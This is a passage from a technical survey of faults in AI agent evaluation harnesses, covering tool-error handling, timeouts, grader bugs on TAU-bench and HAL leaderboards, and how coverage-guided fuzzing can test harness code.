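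When a tool raises an exception, the harness can either report it to the model or end the run. Inspect reports expected errors, including timeouts, missing permissions and undecodable output, because the model may be able to try something else. Unexpected errors, such as a lost connection to the container, mark the run as an error. This division protects the score by giving the model a chance to recover where it can and by preventing a broken environment from looking like a model failure. Tool writers can override the rule, though, and a broad exception handler inside a tool defeats it completely.

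Code can break even a clear rule in its less common paths. Inspect can host other harnesses, such as Claude Code, through a component called the agent bridge. Until September 2026, an unexpected exception in a tool called through the bridge did not fail the run, although the same exception in one of Inspect's native tools did. When several operations run at once, Python can raise their exceptions together as a group. Such a group could hide a fatal tool error until UK AISI fixed the bug in October.

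The opposite mistake turns an ordinary result into an exception. If a command exited without reading the input that Inspect had sent it, Inspect raised an exception instead of returning the exit status and error message. The model could have used that message to correct the command. The changelog describes a related failure, a broken connection to the command's input, as intermittent. It probably occurred only when the command exited before Inspect had finished writing.

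### Commands that run on after a timeout

A time limit prevents one stuck command from using up the whole run. When the limit expires, the harness should stop the command and any processes it started, then give the model any output produced so far. Codex used to return only an error line saying the command had timed out. *Include command output when sending timeout to model (#3576)* added the output. Before that change, if a test run in the auth.ts task had printed three failures and then hung, the model would not have seen those failures.

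It is worse if the harness reports that a command has stopped when it has not. Joshi found this in Crewroom, their own desktop harness. In a single run, the harness reported that a command had timed out at its 3-second limit, but the command kept running, finished its work and held the turn for 45 seconds. A related fault appeared in three runs out of three. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported the command as aborted, but it ran to completion.

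The false report can damage the task as well as waste time. A model that treats a command as stopped may start it again, so that two copies write to the same files or database, or it may read a file just before the original command changes it. The lost time matters most in benchmarks with strict time limits. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 programming tasks, Simple Strands Agent typically scored 5–10% higher once its developers removed the limits on memory and on the agent's running time. The gap shows that such scores are sensitive to time, but slow downloads and busy model servers also contribute to it, so it doesn't measure the effect of timeout faults alone.

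A common cause is that the harness stops the wrong process. It usually starts a shell, which starts the actual command. Killing only the shell can leave the command running, and if the command still holds the output channel open, a harness that waits for the end of the output will keep waiting. With containers, the harness may run a small client program that starts the command inside the container, and killing the client does not necessarily stop the command.

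Some sandboxes are designed to leave a command running after it times out. According to Cloudflare, a timeout in its sandbox raises an error for the caller and closes the connection, but the process continues until the caller deletes the session or destroys the sandbox. If a harness reports this error to the model as "command stopped", the message is wrong even though the sandbox behaved as documented.

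A harness can reliably stop a command by killing the command's whole process group. In a container used for nothing else, it can instead kill every process except the one that keeps the container alive. The harness can also let the command continue and report that it is still running. Claude Code has moved long-running commands to the background instead of killing them since October 2025, according to a copy of its changelog published by Claude Fast. This preserves work such as a slow build, but the harness has to track each command, report when it finishes and stop it if it is still running when the run ends.

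A slow operation can also make later tool calls fail. Inspect had a bug in which a service inside the sandbox stopped responding after one slow request, and the only fix was to destroy the sandbox. Every later call to that service would have failed, whatever the model did.

### Placing the result in the context

Finally, the harness puts the result into the message format that the model's provider expects, and the content of the result can make the request fail. LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many providers, used to send tool results that were JSON objects to Google's Gemini models as the function response itself. Google's service rejected any such object that contained a field named "$ref". That field is common in formal descriptions of web APIs, so if a model downloaded one with a valid command, Google's service could reject the next request. Inspect now wraps the object in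 another field.

Other conversion faults lose information without stopping the run. Inspect's bridge used to turn images returned by tools into text before they reached the hosted agent. The changelog also lists a fix to "send a tool error to the model" for Groq and Mistral, two model providers, which suggests that their models had not been receiving such errors. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's report is itself a tool result. Inspect applied its output limit to these reports twice, so a long report could lose its conclusions.

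A result can also disappear after the model has seen it, because some harnesses blank out old results when the context window fills up. Joshi describes keeping one line for each result instead, such as "ran X, exit 0, 40 lines", so that the model still has a record of what it has done. Removing the whole message is riskier. *Silent Tool Truncation* describes cases in LangGraph, a framework from LangChain's developers, in which a summarising step dropped tool results but kept the corresponding calls. LangGraph requires every call to have a result, so the run could fail with a message-format error several steps away from the code that had removed the message.

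## Faults in ending, grading and recording a run

Once the tests in the auth.ts session pass and the model reports the fix, the model's work is done, but the run still needs a score. The run has to end in a way the benchmark recognises, the grader has to examine the right evidence, and the evaluation harness has to store the verdict. A fault at any of these points can turn a solved task into a recorded failure, which the model has no chance to correct.

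According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), many graders check the state left by the agent's calls, such as the contents of a database. MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, instead grades a change by checking the request the agent sent, and never reads back the result.

### Episodes that never reached the grader

TAU-bench tests agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public site hosted at Princeton University, ran the benchmark's 50 airline tasks with two harnesses. Tool-Calling was written for TAU-bench, and HAL's own Generalist is meant for any benchmark. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) compares them on the 41 tasks whose reference solution (a list of calls known to solve the task) reads or changes the database. Across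 the nine models that HAL had run in both harnesses, accuracy was 13 percentage points lower with the Generalist. A reader could conclude that a general-purpose harness lowers accuracy.

The gap came from how episodes (single attempts at a task) ended. TAU-bench grades an episode only when it formally ends, either when the agent calls a terminating tool, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer answers a message with a stop token. The Generalist runs its own loop until it judges the work done, then sends the customer one closing message and exits. If it had not transferred the customer earlier, the simulated customer usually didn't answer with the stop token, and no further step followed. In those cases the grader never ran, and HAL stored a reward of zero.

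The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agents had not run out of steps.

Liu graded the missing episodes by replaying the agent's logged tool calls in the version of TAU-bench that HAL specifies and applying the benchmark's own reward function, without running any model. The Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's accuracy hardly changed, and the two ended up tied overall.

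| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

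The tie is an average across nine models. After the correction, the Generalist leads by about ten points with two models and trails with the other seven, in five cases by three points or less. Each model's Generalist figure comes from only 40 to 82 episodes, too few to detect differences that small.

Most of the improvement came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. TAU-bench passes these tasks if the database ends unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. These passes do not show that the agent helped the customer, although Tool-Calling benefits from the same rule. Tasks that require a change to the database are a stricter test, because an untouched database fails. On those, the Generalist rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and in each of the 23 newly passing episodes the agent had made the required change itself. The per-model figures imply that somewhat under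 80 episodes in total went from failure to pass, so these 23 are a little under a third. The audit is strong evidence that HAL graded the two harnesses unequally, but it establishes fewer solved tasks recorded as failures than the 13-point rise suggests.

The offline grading is also inexact. On Generalist episodes that the grader had already scored, it matched the recorded reward 84% of the time, and in almost every mismatch it failed an episode that had been recorded as a pass. The correction may therefore be too small.

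The leaderboard did not reveal the problem. In March 2026, HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page had columns for accuracy, cost and number of runs, but none for graded episodes. It listed OpenAI's o3 twice, at 54% and 20%.

A model can also end a task incorrectly because the harness explained poorly how to end it. Agents in AppWorld, a benchmark set in simulated apps, finish by calling a completion function, and some tasks require them to call it without an answer. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a prompt that did not make this clear. Many agents submitted a report instead, and 14.9% of tasks failed for that reason alone, although the agent had done the work. With a clearer description, one agent in 1,251 made the mistake.

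A timeout is a more ambiguous ending. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that timeouts account for over half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 overall, though the share ranges from 18% with Gemini-CLI to 68% with Claude Code. These failures follow the benchmark's published rules, so they aren't faults in the same sense, but a slow harness can make a model look incapable when it only needed more time.

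### Graders that reject correct work

Even when the grader runs, it can give the wrong result, most simply by crashing. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, reports that one of 361 tasks scored zero because the benchmark's evaluator used a variable that had no value.

Tests that require more than the instructions state do greater damage. Buchanan and colleagues audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found 28 that needed repair. In 57% of those, the tests did not match the instructions. One task asked for a faster database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention. In five tasks, repairs mainly to the tests raised the pass rate from at most 15% to over 50%. Across 19 agents, the full set of repairs changed individual scores by up to 12 points and leaderboard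 positions by up to three places.

Most of these faults are in individual tasks, so they affect any harness that attempts those tasks. A bug in shared grading code can affect several tasks at once. When the same researchers applied their method to 34 tasks under development for another benchmark, Harbor-Index, manual review found two grader bugs that together affected 13 tasks. One grader ran the agent's program twice, and another mishandled special characters.

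### A grader that changes what it grades

TAU-bench's reward function changes the database it grades, which can corrupt a later reading. It hashes the database as the agent left it, then resets the database, replays the reference solution, hashes the result and compares the two hashes. It never restores the agent's version. The first verdict is unaffected because the function hashes the agent's version before the reset, and TAU-bench's own runner doesn't read the database afterwards.

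The harness used in Chen (2026), *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, rescored each episode after the session ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the grader compared the correct answer with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye would pass the database check.

In 4,320 episodes of retail tasks, the harness recorded 4,194 database passes. Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls against a clean database and found 2,883 passes. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay reproduced all 33,402 tool results character for character. The 137 episodes that hit the step limit kept their original labels, as expected, because they never passed through the faulty code.

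This fault raised scores unevenly. Correcting it lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 33.6 points and Qwen3.7-Plus's by 24.5. The two models had been nearly level, at 98.0% and 97.7%, but after the correction Qwen3.7-Plus led by 8.8 points. A grader that passes nearly everything hides differences between models as well as overstating their success.

Chen also built a set of tests for graders. Five are invariants:

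- Scoring an episode must not change the state under examination.
- Scoring it twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which a grader scores episodes must not matter.
- If the grader raises an exception, it must restore the state and pass the exception on.
- After a session ends, the environment must still hold what the agent left there.

Three further tests use episodes whose correct grade is known. The grader must fail an episode that accomplishes nothing, pass the reference solution, and accept a valid alternative spelling of a required answer.

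To see what these tests could catch, Chen wrote 21 faulty versions of the reward function, covering seven kinds of defect. Each version was run on three task sets, which were TAU-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small purpose-built set. Of the 63 combinations of version and task set, 57 behaved observably differently from the correct grader, and the tests caught 54 of those. The tests reported no faults in a repaired grader. A simpler suite, built from weaker versions of the same checks, caught 20 fewer but took a little over half the time.

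All three misses involved a grader that catches and hides its own exception. The relevant test depends on seeing an exception, so when none appeared, the result was recorded as not applicable. The tests also failed to detect that TAU-bench accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one. Chen invented all the defects, so 54 out of 57 is not an estimate of how many unknown bugs the tests would find. An attempt to apply the tests to AppWorld failed because a program outside AppWorld could not reconstruct the correct final state.

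### Records that misdescribe the run

The same reward function also contaminates the record of the agent's actions. TAU-bench's environment adds every action it executes to a list, including those the grader replays, and HAL stored this list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete reference solution.

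Anyone who reads such records to explain a failure, or trains a model on them, is working partly from the grader's actions. These extra actions usually come at the end of a record, but in episodes with a transfer to a human, the Generalist's closing message follows them, which makes them harder to remove. Liu's first count covered only the end of each record and missed 73 Generalist episodes.

Missing evidence can also hide grading errors. When *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) withheld screenshots from two AI judges looking for such errors, each found roughly half as many correct runs marked as failures.

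In a separate fault, HAL counted the tokens from some model calls twice, which inflated its cost figures. Its logging library records a call once for a wrapper function and once for the request inside it, with the same token count in both entries, and HAL added up all the entries. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 evaluations and correct in 46. One result for Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 when the true cost was $74.99, and both are plausible costs for fifty tasks. Because the doubling depended on the harness and the model provider, it distorted cost comparisons between agents as well as the overall scale.

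### Grading old runs again

If a benchmark's developers later improve the grader, old and new scores are not directly comparable. τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, therefore includes a command that regrades saved trajectories with new code. Liu tested this command on public trajectories from three sets of tasks.

For the banking tasks, the developers had announced that scores would change. The new grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. For the airline tasks, a new release had changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks without warning that scores were no longer comparable. Applying the new criteria to 800 old episodes changed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

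The telecom tasks exposed a real bug in how the command detects "solo" mode, which determines the tools a replay needs. The command checks for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every call to one of those tools returned a "not found" message. A recent change had made replays lenient to keep old files usable, so the command printed a warning for each call and continued without raising an error. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. A file from the agent with the expected name kept its original score, which isolates the name check as the cause.

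Replays can go wrong even when the code identifies the mode correctly. τ²-bench avoids the contamination in TAU-bench by replaying the agent's calls and the reference solution in separate, fresh environments. But Chen cites user reports that the replay may still not reproduce the state the agent left, because some tools return different results at different times and some save a change before reporting an error.

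### Sound components that fail together

Few of these faults would stand out in a review of one component. As Liu points out, they arose where sensible choices interacted, often in code that different people had written at different times. It is sensible to grade an episode when it ends, and for a general harness to finish with a closing message. Replaying the reference solution in the real environment gives the grader an accurate answer to compare against, and adding up every logged call is a natural way to avoid missing one.

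Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, describe the same pattern within a single 3,700-line harness for evaluating agents that do machine-learning research. The harness had a Python client and a Go backend. A parameter's default value in one language masked the verdict computed in the other, and the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Such a default is harmless as long as the other side always supplies a value under the expected name. Unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the output all missed the fault, and the developers found it only by examining the database in detail. Gilda and Gilda do not report how many results it affected.

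Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because most interactive benchmarks share the conditions that produced these, but the direct evidence covers only two leaderboards. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) partly supports this expectation with a wider survey of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None of them reported the number of failed, broken or skipped runs next to the score. Of 51 scoring paths, 11 counted broken runs as part of the score, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and 9 logged them somewhere a reader of the score would not see. Missing grades would therefore be hard to notice in most projects, but the survey did not measure how often they occur.

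### Reporting how much was graded

Liu reported the three HAL faults on 3 September 2026. The maintainers reproduced all three and added notices dated 5 October. They now describe the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's, and warn that some costs are too high and that the records contain the reference actions. The scores, costs and archived records are unchanged, and anyone who downloaded them earlier will not see the notices. By 3 November, the maintainers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to the reports about their code.

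Liu proposes several checks that take little work. Each recorded action should have a label showing whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took it. Cost totals should include each model response only once, and the leaderboard should show the ratio of the total over all log entries to the total without duplicates, since a ratio of exactly two clearly indicates a bug. Every score should include the version of the grader that produced it. A command that regrades old runs should list the verdicts it changed and stop if too many tool results differ from the originals. The archive should include any corrections in a machine-readable file.

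The most useful check for the faults in this section is the graded fraction, the share of episodes that reached the grader. Besides warning the reader, it limits how wrong a score can be. If *a* is the recorded accuracy, with ungraded episodes counted as failures, and *g* is the graded fraction, then grading every episode would give an accuracy between

a and a + (1 − g)

For the Generalist, with *a* = 0.30 and *g* = 0.51, the range is 0.30 to 0.79. For Tool-Calling, the range is only two points wide. A reader who saw both ranges would not have concluded that the Generalist was worse.

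Leaving out the ungraded episodes would have given a score of 0.59 (0.30 divided by 0.51), well above the 0.43 that Liu obtained by grading them. The ungraded episodes passed less than half as often as the graded ones, so the graded episodes were not a representative sample. When the trajectories are available, grading the ungraded episodes is better than counting them as failures or dropping them.

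Verdicts can be wrong even when the graded fraction is 100%, as more than a quarter were in Chen's experiment. Detecting such faults requires putting runs with known outcomes through the whole system. A scripted model that does nothing should appear in the final results as a failure, and one that follows the reference solution as a success. The do-nothing script would have exposed Chen's scoring fault, and a script certain to fail would have exposed the mismatch between Python and Go.

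## How coverage-guided fuzzing works on harness code

A scripted run with a known outcome can only catch faults that somebody thought to test for. Many harness faults have triggers that few engineers would think of, such as two calls to the same tool in one reply, or an output between 20,000 and 40,000 characters long. A fuzzer can find these triggers without anyone foreseeing them.

Purely random inputs rarely get past a program's first checks. The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation-Based Fuzzing* puts the chance that seven random printable characters spell "http://" at about one in 75 trillion. A coverage-guided fuzzer therefore starts from valid inputs and changes them slightly.

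### The search loop

The pseudocode below adapts a general algorithm from *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* by Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018).

```
corpus = seed inputs
repeat until time runs out:
    parent = choose an input from the corpus
    child  = mutate(parent)
    run the instrumented program on child
    if an oracle detects a fault:
        save minimise(child)
    else if child reached new code:
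        add child to the corpus
```

Seeds are the starting inputs, and the corpus is the collection that grows from them. For a harness, a seed could be a model's reply saved from an earlier run. An instrumented program contains small probes that record which parts of it run. The simplest oracle is a crash. Some fuzzers, including libFuzzer, stop at the first crash by default, while others, such as AFL, keep looking for more.

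Minimising an input means removing as much of it as possible while it still triggers the fault, which makes the cause easier to find. AFL's minimiser deletes blocks of decreasing size and replaces many of the remaining characters with zeros, keeping each change only if the program still crashes.

### Recognising new behaviour

AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) popularised this kind of search. According to its design notes, which its successor AFL++ publishes as *Technical Details*, AFL measures coverage by recording edges, which are moves from one block of code to the next. Edges carry more information than blocks. For example, two runs that visit blocks in the orders A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E cover the same blocks but different edges.

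AFL gives each block a random number. When the program enters a block, AFL combines that number with a shifted copy of the previous block's number, uses the result as a position in a 64 kB table, and adds one to the counter there. Without the shift, the edge from A to B would share a counter with the edge from B to A. Different edges still sometimes share a position, and in a program with 10,000 branches this affects about 7% of edges.

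AFL also groups the counts into ranges, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 7. A loop that runs twice instead of once therefore counts as new behaviour, but one that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not. In a harness, this would distinguish a reply with two tool calls from a reply with one, even if both run the same lines. Triggering the TanStack bug, which dropped one of two results, required a reply with two tool calls.

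The design notes compare several rules for keeping inputs, using GNU patch, a program that applies changes to files, and starting from a dummy text file. Mutation without coverage feedback reached 265 edges. Keeping inputs that reached new blocks brought coverage to 1,130 edges, and keeping those that reached new edges brought it to 2,070. AFL's full method, which also considers how many times each edge runs, reached 2,597. The comparison covers only one program and the document is old, but the differences are large.

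A toy example in the documentation for LLVM's libFuzzer, another widely used fuzzer, shows why coverage feedback helps so much. The program crashes if its input begins with "HI!", and it checks the three characters one at a time. Three random bytes would match about once in 16.8 million attempts. But an input beginning with "H" reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and then has to find only the next character. In the sample run, libFuzzer found four inputs that reached new code among the first 1,696 it tried.

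### Choosing and changing inputs

As the corpus grows, the fuzzer has to choose which inputs to mutate most, which is called seed scheduling. AFL looks for a small set of fast inputs that together cover every edge found so far, and favours those. If any favoured inputs have not yet been mutated, AFL skips 99% of all other inputs. Otherwise it skips 95% of the non-favoured inputs that it has already mutated and 75% of those it has not. AFL keeps the skipped inputs in the corpus because mutating an input that looks redundant now may still reach new code later.

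AFL first mutates inputs systematically by flipping bits, adding small numbers and inserting values that often cause trouble, such as 0 and the largest integer. Later it combines random changes, including deleting blocks and splicing two inputs together. An engineer can also supply a dictionary of fragments, which for a harness might contain field names and the markers around tool calls.

LibFuzzer repeatedly calls one function, the fuzz target, within a single process. It also intercepts comparisons in the program and uses the compared values to guide mutations. Its original developers have moved to another fuzzer, Centipede, and libFuzzer now gets little more than bug fixes. Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, is still built on it.

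Atheris instruments Python's bytecode, the form in which Python runs a program, and treats any uncaught exception as a failure. According to Google's *How the Atheris Python Fuzzer Works* (2020), Atheris reports comparisons between strings or whole numbers to libFuzzer, which helps the search get past "if" statements. For example, if a harness checks whether a reply's status equals "length", the fuzzer can take that word from the comparison. A dictionary lookup such as `item.get("arguments")` is not such a comparison, so it's worth supplying field names by hand.

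### Keeping inputs well formed

Small changes to the bytes of a structured input usually break it. Google's *Atheris* illustrates this with a program that decompresses its input and fails if the result is "FU". Ordinary mutation made no progress after more than four million attempts, because almost every change produced invalid compressed data. A custom mutator used structure-aware mutation, in which it decompressed the data, changed it and compressed it again, and found the failure within seconds.

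Hypothesis, a Python testing library, offers another way to produce well-formed data. The programmer describes the data a test needs, such as a list of objects with text fields, and Hypothesis generates examples. Its function `fuzz_one_input` turns any string of bytes into one such example, so Atheris can mutate the bytes while the program still receives well-formed data. For pure Python code, the Hypothesis documentation instead recommends HypoFuzz, a dedicated tool that adds coverage guidance to existing Hypothesis tests and gives more time to those that seem likely to make progress.

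Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, explains how similar tools convert bytes into inputs. A generator builds the input through a series of choices, such as how many items a list should have, and each choice uses up one or more bytes. The same bytes always produce the same input. The drawback is that changing an early byte can alter every later choice, so a small mutation may produce a completely different input.

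A generator may also have to respect relationships between different parts of an input. Duan, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries*, tested functions in which one argument constrains another, for instance by fixing its shape. When their tool ignored those relationships, the share of valid inputs fell from above 95% to between 32.1% and 52.3%. Harness messages have similar relationships. For example, a tool result must carry the identifier of an earlier call. But testing a harness requires malformed messages as well as valid ones, because a generator that produces only valid messages would never test how the harness handles a reply cut off before its closing bracket.

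### Fuzzing a tool-call parser

The short Python parser below is invented, but each of its branches handles a situation that real harnesses face. It reads a JSON list of tool calls and returns each call's identifier, tool name and arguments.

```python
def read_calls(reply):
    calls, used = [], set()
    for item in json.loads(reply):
        args = item.get("arguments")
        if args is None:               # missing arguments
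            args = {}
        elif isinstance(args, str):    # doubly encoded JSON
            args = json.loads(args)
            if isinstance(args, str):  # encoded a third time
                raise ValueError("arguments are still text")
        if item["id"] in used:         # duplicate id
            continue
        used.add(item["id"])
        calls.append((item["id"], item["name"], args))
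    return calls
```

Arguments are doubly encoded when the model sends them as a string that itself contains JSON, instead of as a JSON object. Suppose that the harness turns any ValueError, including the one Python raises for malformed JSON, into an error message for the model. The fuzz target should then ignore ValueErrors and let other exceptions through. The only seed is a valid call of 50 bytes:

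`[{"id":"a","name":"ls","arguments":{"dir":"src"}}]`

Changing any letter of "arguments" to another ordinary character leaves valid JSON without an "arguments" field, which reaches the first branch. About one in 15 random single-byte replacements does this. The doubly encoded branch is much harder to reach. The direct route takes six insertions, with a quotation mark on each side of the arguments and a backslash before each of the four quotation marks inside them. Most half-finished versions are invalid JSON and reach no new code in the parser, so the fuzzer discards them. A byte-level fuzzer would have to make all six insertions at once or copy the right block of text to exactly the right place.

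A structure-aware mutator can decode the JSON, change the objects and encode them again. To reach every branch, it only needs to delete fields, replace values with their own JSON text and copy list items.

| Input to change | Change | New input | New branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Delete "arguments" | `[{"id":"a","name":"ls"}]` | Missing arguments |
| Seed | Replace the arguments with their JSON text | `[{"id":"a","name":"ls","arguments":"{\"dir\":\"src\"}"}]` | Doubly encoded JSON |
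| The doubly encoded call | Replace the arguments with their JSON text again | `[{"id":"a","name":"ls","arguments":"\"{\\\"dir\\\":\\\"src\\\"}\""}]` | Encoded a third time |
| The call without arguments | Copy the whole call | `[{"id":"a","name":"ls"},{"id":"a","name":"ls"}]` | Duplicate id |

The triply encoded call is one change away from an input the fuzzer has already kept. By contrast, a string of 18 random printable characters would match `[{"arguments":""}]`, the shortest reply that reaches even the doubly encoded branch, about once in 5 × 10³⁵ attempts.

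The search also finds a crash when the mutator deletes "id". The lookup `item["id"]` then raises a KeyError that the harness does not handle, and Atheris reports a failure. A minimiser could reduce even a long reply to `[{}]`, which would make the cause obvious.

The duplicate-id branch is more troubling because the parser skips the second call without raising an exception. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes adds the input to its corpus and reports nothing. To detect the lost call, the test must check that every call has exactly one result.

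### What to instrument and what to replace

In a real harness, the most useful code to instrument is the code that handles the model's replies and their consequences, including parsing, argument checks, tool dispatch, the assembly of tool results, compaction and the decision to stop. According to LLVM, instrumenting large supporting libraries as well inflates the coverage data and slows the fuzzer down. New paths inside a network library would also fill the corpus with inputs that reach nothing new in the harness. Atheris can instrument single functions or whole imported libraries, and users can exclude modules by name.

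The fuzz target also can't call the real model. LLVM's rules require a fuzz target to be fast and as deterministic as possible, and libFuzzer works best when each input takes less than 10 milliseconds. At that speed, a million inputs take under three hours. If each input required one five-second model reply, they would take 58 days, and the replies would cost money. Randomness is a more basic problem. If the model can answer the same request differently each time, there is no way to tell whether a new path came from the fuzzer's mutation or from the model, and a failure may not recur when an engineer tries to reproduce it.

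When a scripted model replaces the real one, the fuzzer's input is the list of replies that the scripted model sends to the harness. Every mutation then changes what the harness has to handle, including replies that a real model might produce only once in thousands of runs.

Tools need stand-ins too, because a mutated shell command could delete files or contact a real server. A stand-in tool returns prepared output, which the fuzzer can also mutate, for instance by cutting it off partway through a multi-byte character. Clocks, random identifiers and anything else that varies between runs should have fixed values. The harness must also start each run from a clean state, or an input may fail because of what an earlier one left behind.

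### How much harness code existing tests reach

Fuzzing would add little if developers' tests already exercised this code thoroughly. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it those tests reach in ten popular open-source agents, seven written mainly in Python and three in TypeScript or JavaScript. Their analysis tool traced the model's output through each program to find the LLM-dependent code. This code made up 22.35% of lines on average but 31.71% of branches, so it branches more often than the rest of the code.

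On average, the existing tests ran 44.27% of the LLM-dependent lines and 41.18% of the branches. Xiong and colleagues also calculated a mutation score, which measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, changing the code rather than the inputs so that each copy has one small artificial fault. The tests "kill" a mutant if any test that passed on the original program fails on that copy. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed, and it averaged 33.60%.

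In the parser above, a mutant might change `in used` to `not in used`, so that the parser skips the first call. A test that only checks for crashes would pass on both versions, and the mutant would survive. A test that checks the returned list would kill it.

| Agent | Lines run (%) | Branches run (%) | Mutation score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8 | 83.1 | 70.9 |
| Roo Code | 68.1 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
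| OpenClaw | 56.7 | 50.6 | 53.2 |
| OpenHands | 54.9 | 53.4 | 41.7 |
| Aider | 53.9 | 48.9 | 35.1 |
| SWE-agent | 44.8 | 44.2 | 24.1 |
| Browser Use | 28.3 | 25.5 | 25.2 |
| PR-Agent | 27.1 | 25.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| RD-Agent | 5.4 | 6.7 | 3.6 |

Coverage varied widely between projects, and the averages give each project equal weight whatever its size. In the projects as a whole, tests ran 49.48% of lines and 36.84% of branches, so coverage of the LLM-dependent code was slightly lower on one measure and slightly higher on the other. The results suggest that these projects are thinly tested in general, including the code that decides what happens to a model's reply. They don't show that developers neglect LLM-dependent code in particular.

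To see which decisions the tests missed, the researchers sampled 700 branch conditions in the LLM-dependent code and sorted them by purpose. The tests never reached 49.86% of the conditions, covered some outcomes of 24.57%, and covered every outcome of 25.57%. Conditions that handle tool actions had the highest rate of full coverage, at 38.18%. Error recovery had one of the lowest, at 17.65%, though that figure is based on only 51 conditions. The rate was lower still, at 14.29%, for conditions that coordinate the agent's overall work.

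The weakness in error recovery matters for benchmarks because this code can determine whether a failed call is reported to the model or ends the run. Nearly half of the sampled conditions check whether a value is present or has the expected structure, as the parser does for missing and doubly encoded arguments. Tests fully covered only 22.12% of these conditions.

All ten projects use stand-ins for models in their tests, so stand-ins alone do not guarantee good coverage. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's high coverage to reusable helpers that make it easy to script valid model replies, sequences of exchanges and the servers around them. OpenClaw's tests build these setups case by case, so trying many variations is laborious. This explanation comes from inspecting two projects, not from an experiment, but a fuzzer would need the same helpers. Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester,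 a test generator for harnesses, which raised coverage in all ten agents.

### Covered code can still be wrong

Running a line of code does not show that it produced the right result. About 38% of Xiong and colleagues' mutants (artificial faults) survived because no test ran the faulty code. Another 26% survived because the tests that ran the faulty code did not detect the difference. More coverage alone would not have exposed that second group. A fuzzer with only a crash oracle likewise misses faults that produce wrong results without crashing.

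Coverage also doesn't guide a fuzzer toward a missing check. If a model sends the number 5 as a call's arguments, the example parser accepts it and passes it to the tool. The parser has no branch for that case, so a fuzzer could cover every existing branch without trying a number. If it did try one, it would not keep the input, because the input would reach no new branch.

The number of crashes a fuzzer reports can be just as misleading. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 crashing inputs for one program, all of which AFL had classed as unique because they followed different paths. Nine distinct fixes stopped them all from crashing. For a harness, counting distinct fixes is far more informative than counting failing inputs.

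### Testing the fuzzers themselves

Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. To see whether the problems mattered, they compared AFL with AFLFast, a variant that schedules seeds differently. On one program, a single AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs, the ranking reversed, with medians of 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast.

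Running time and seeds could change the outcome too. On another program, AFLFast led by nearly 40 crashes to none at the 13-hour mark, but by the end of a full day its lead had shrunk to 52 against 39. On the first program, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs with an empty seed. With a small non-empty seed it found 24, which was statistically indistinguishable from AFL's 23.

They recommend repeated runs with a statistical test, several sets of seeds, runs of at least 24 hours and, where possible, programs with known bugs. Böhme and colleagues later recommended testing on at least ten programs, with ten runs of at least 12 hours on each. Many researchers have not followed such advice. In *SoK* (2024), Schloegel, Bars and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that 61% used no standard benchmark. They also tried to reproduce results from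 eight papers and could not fully support their claims.

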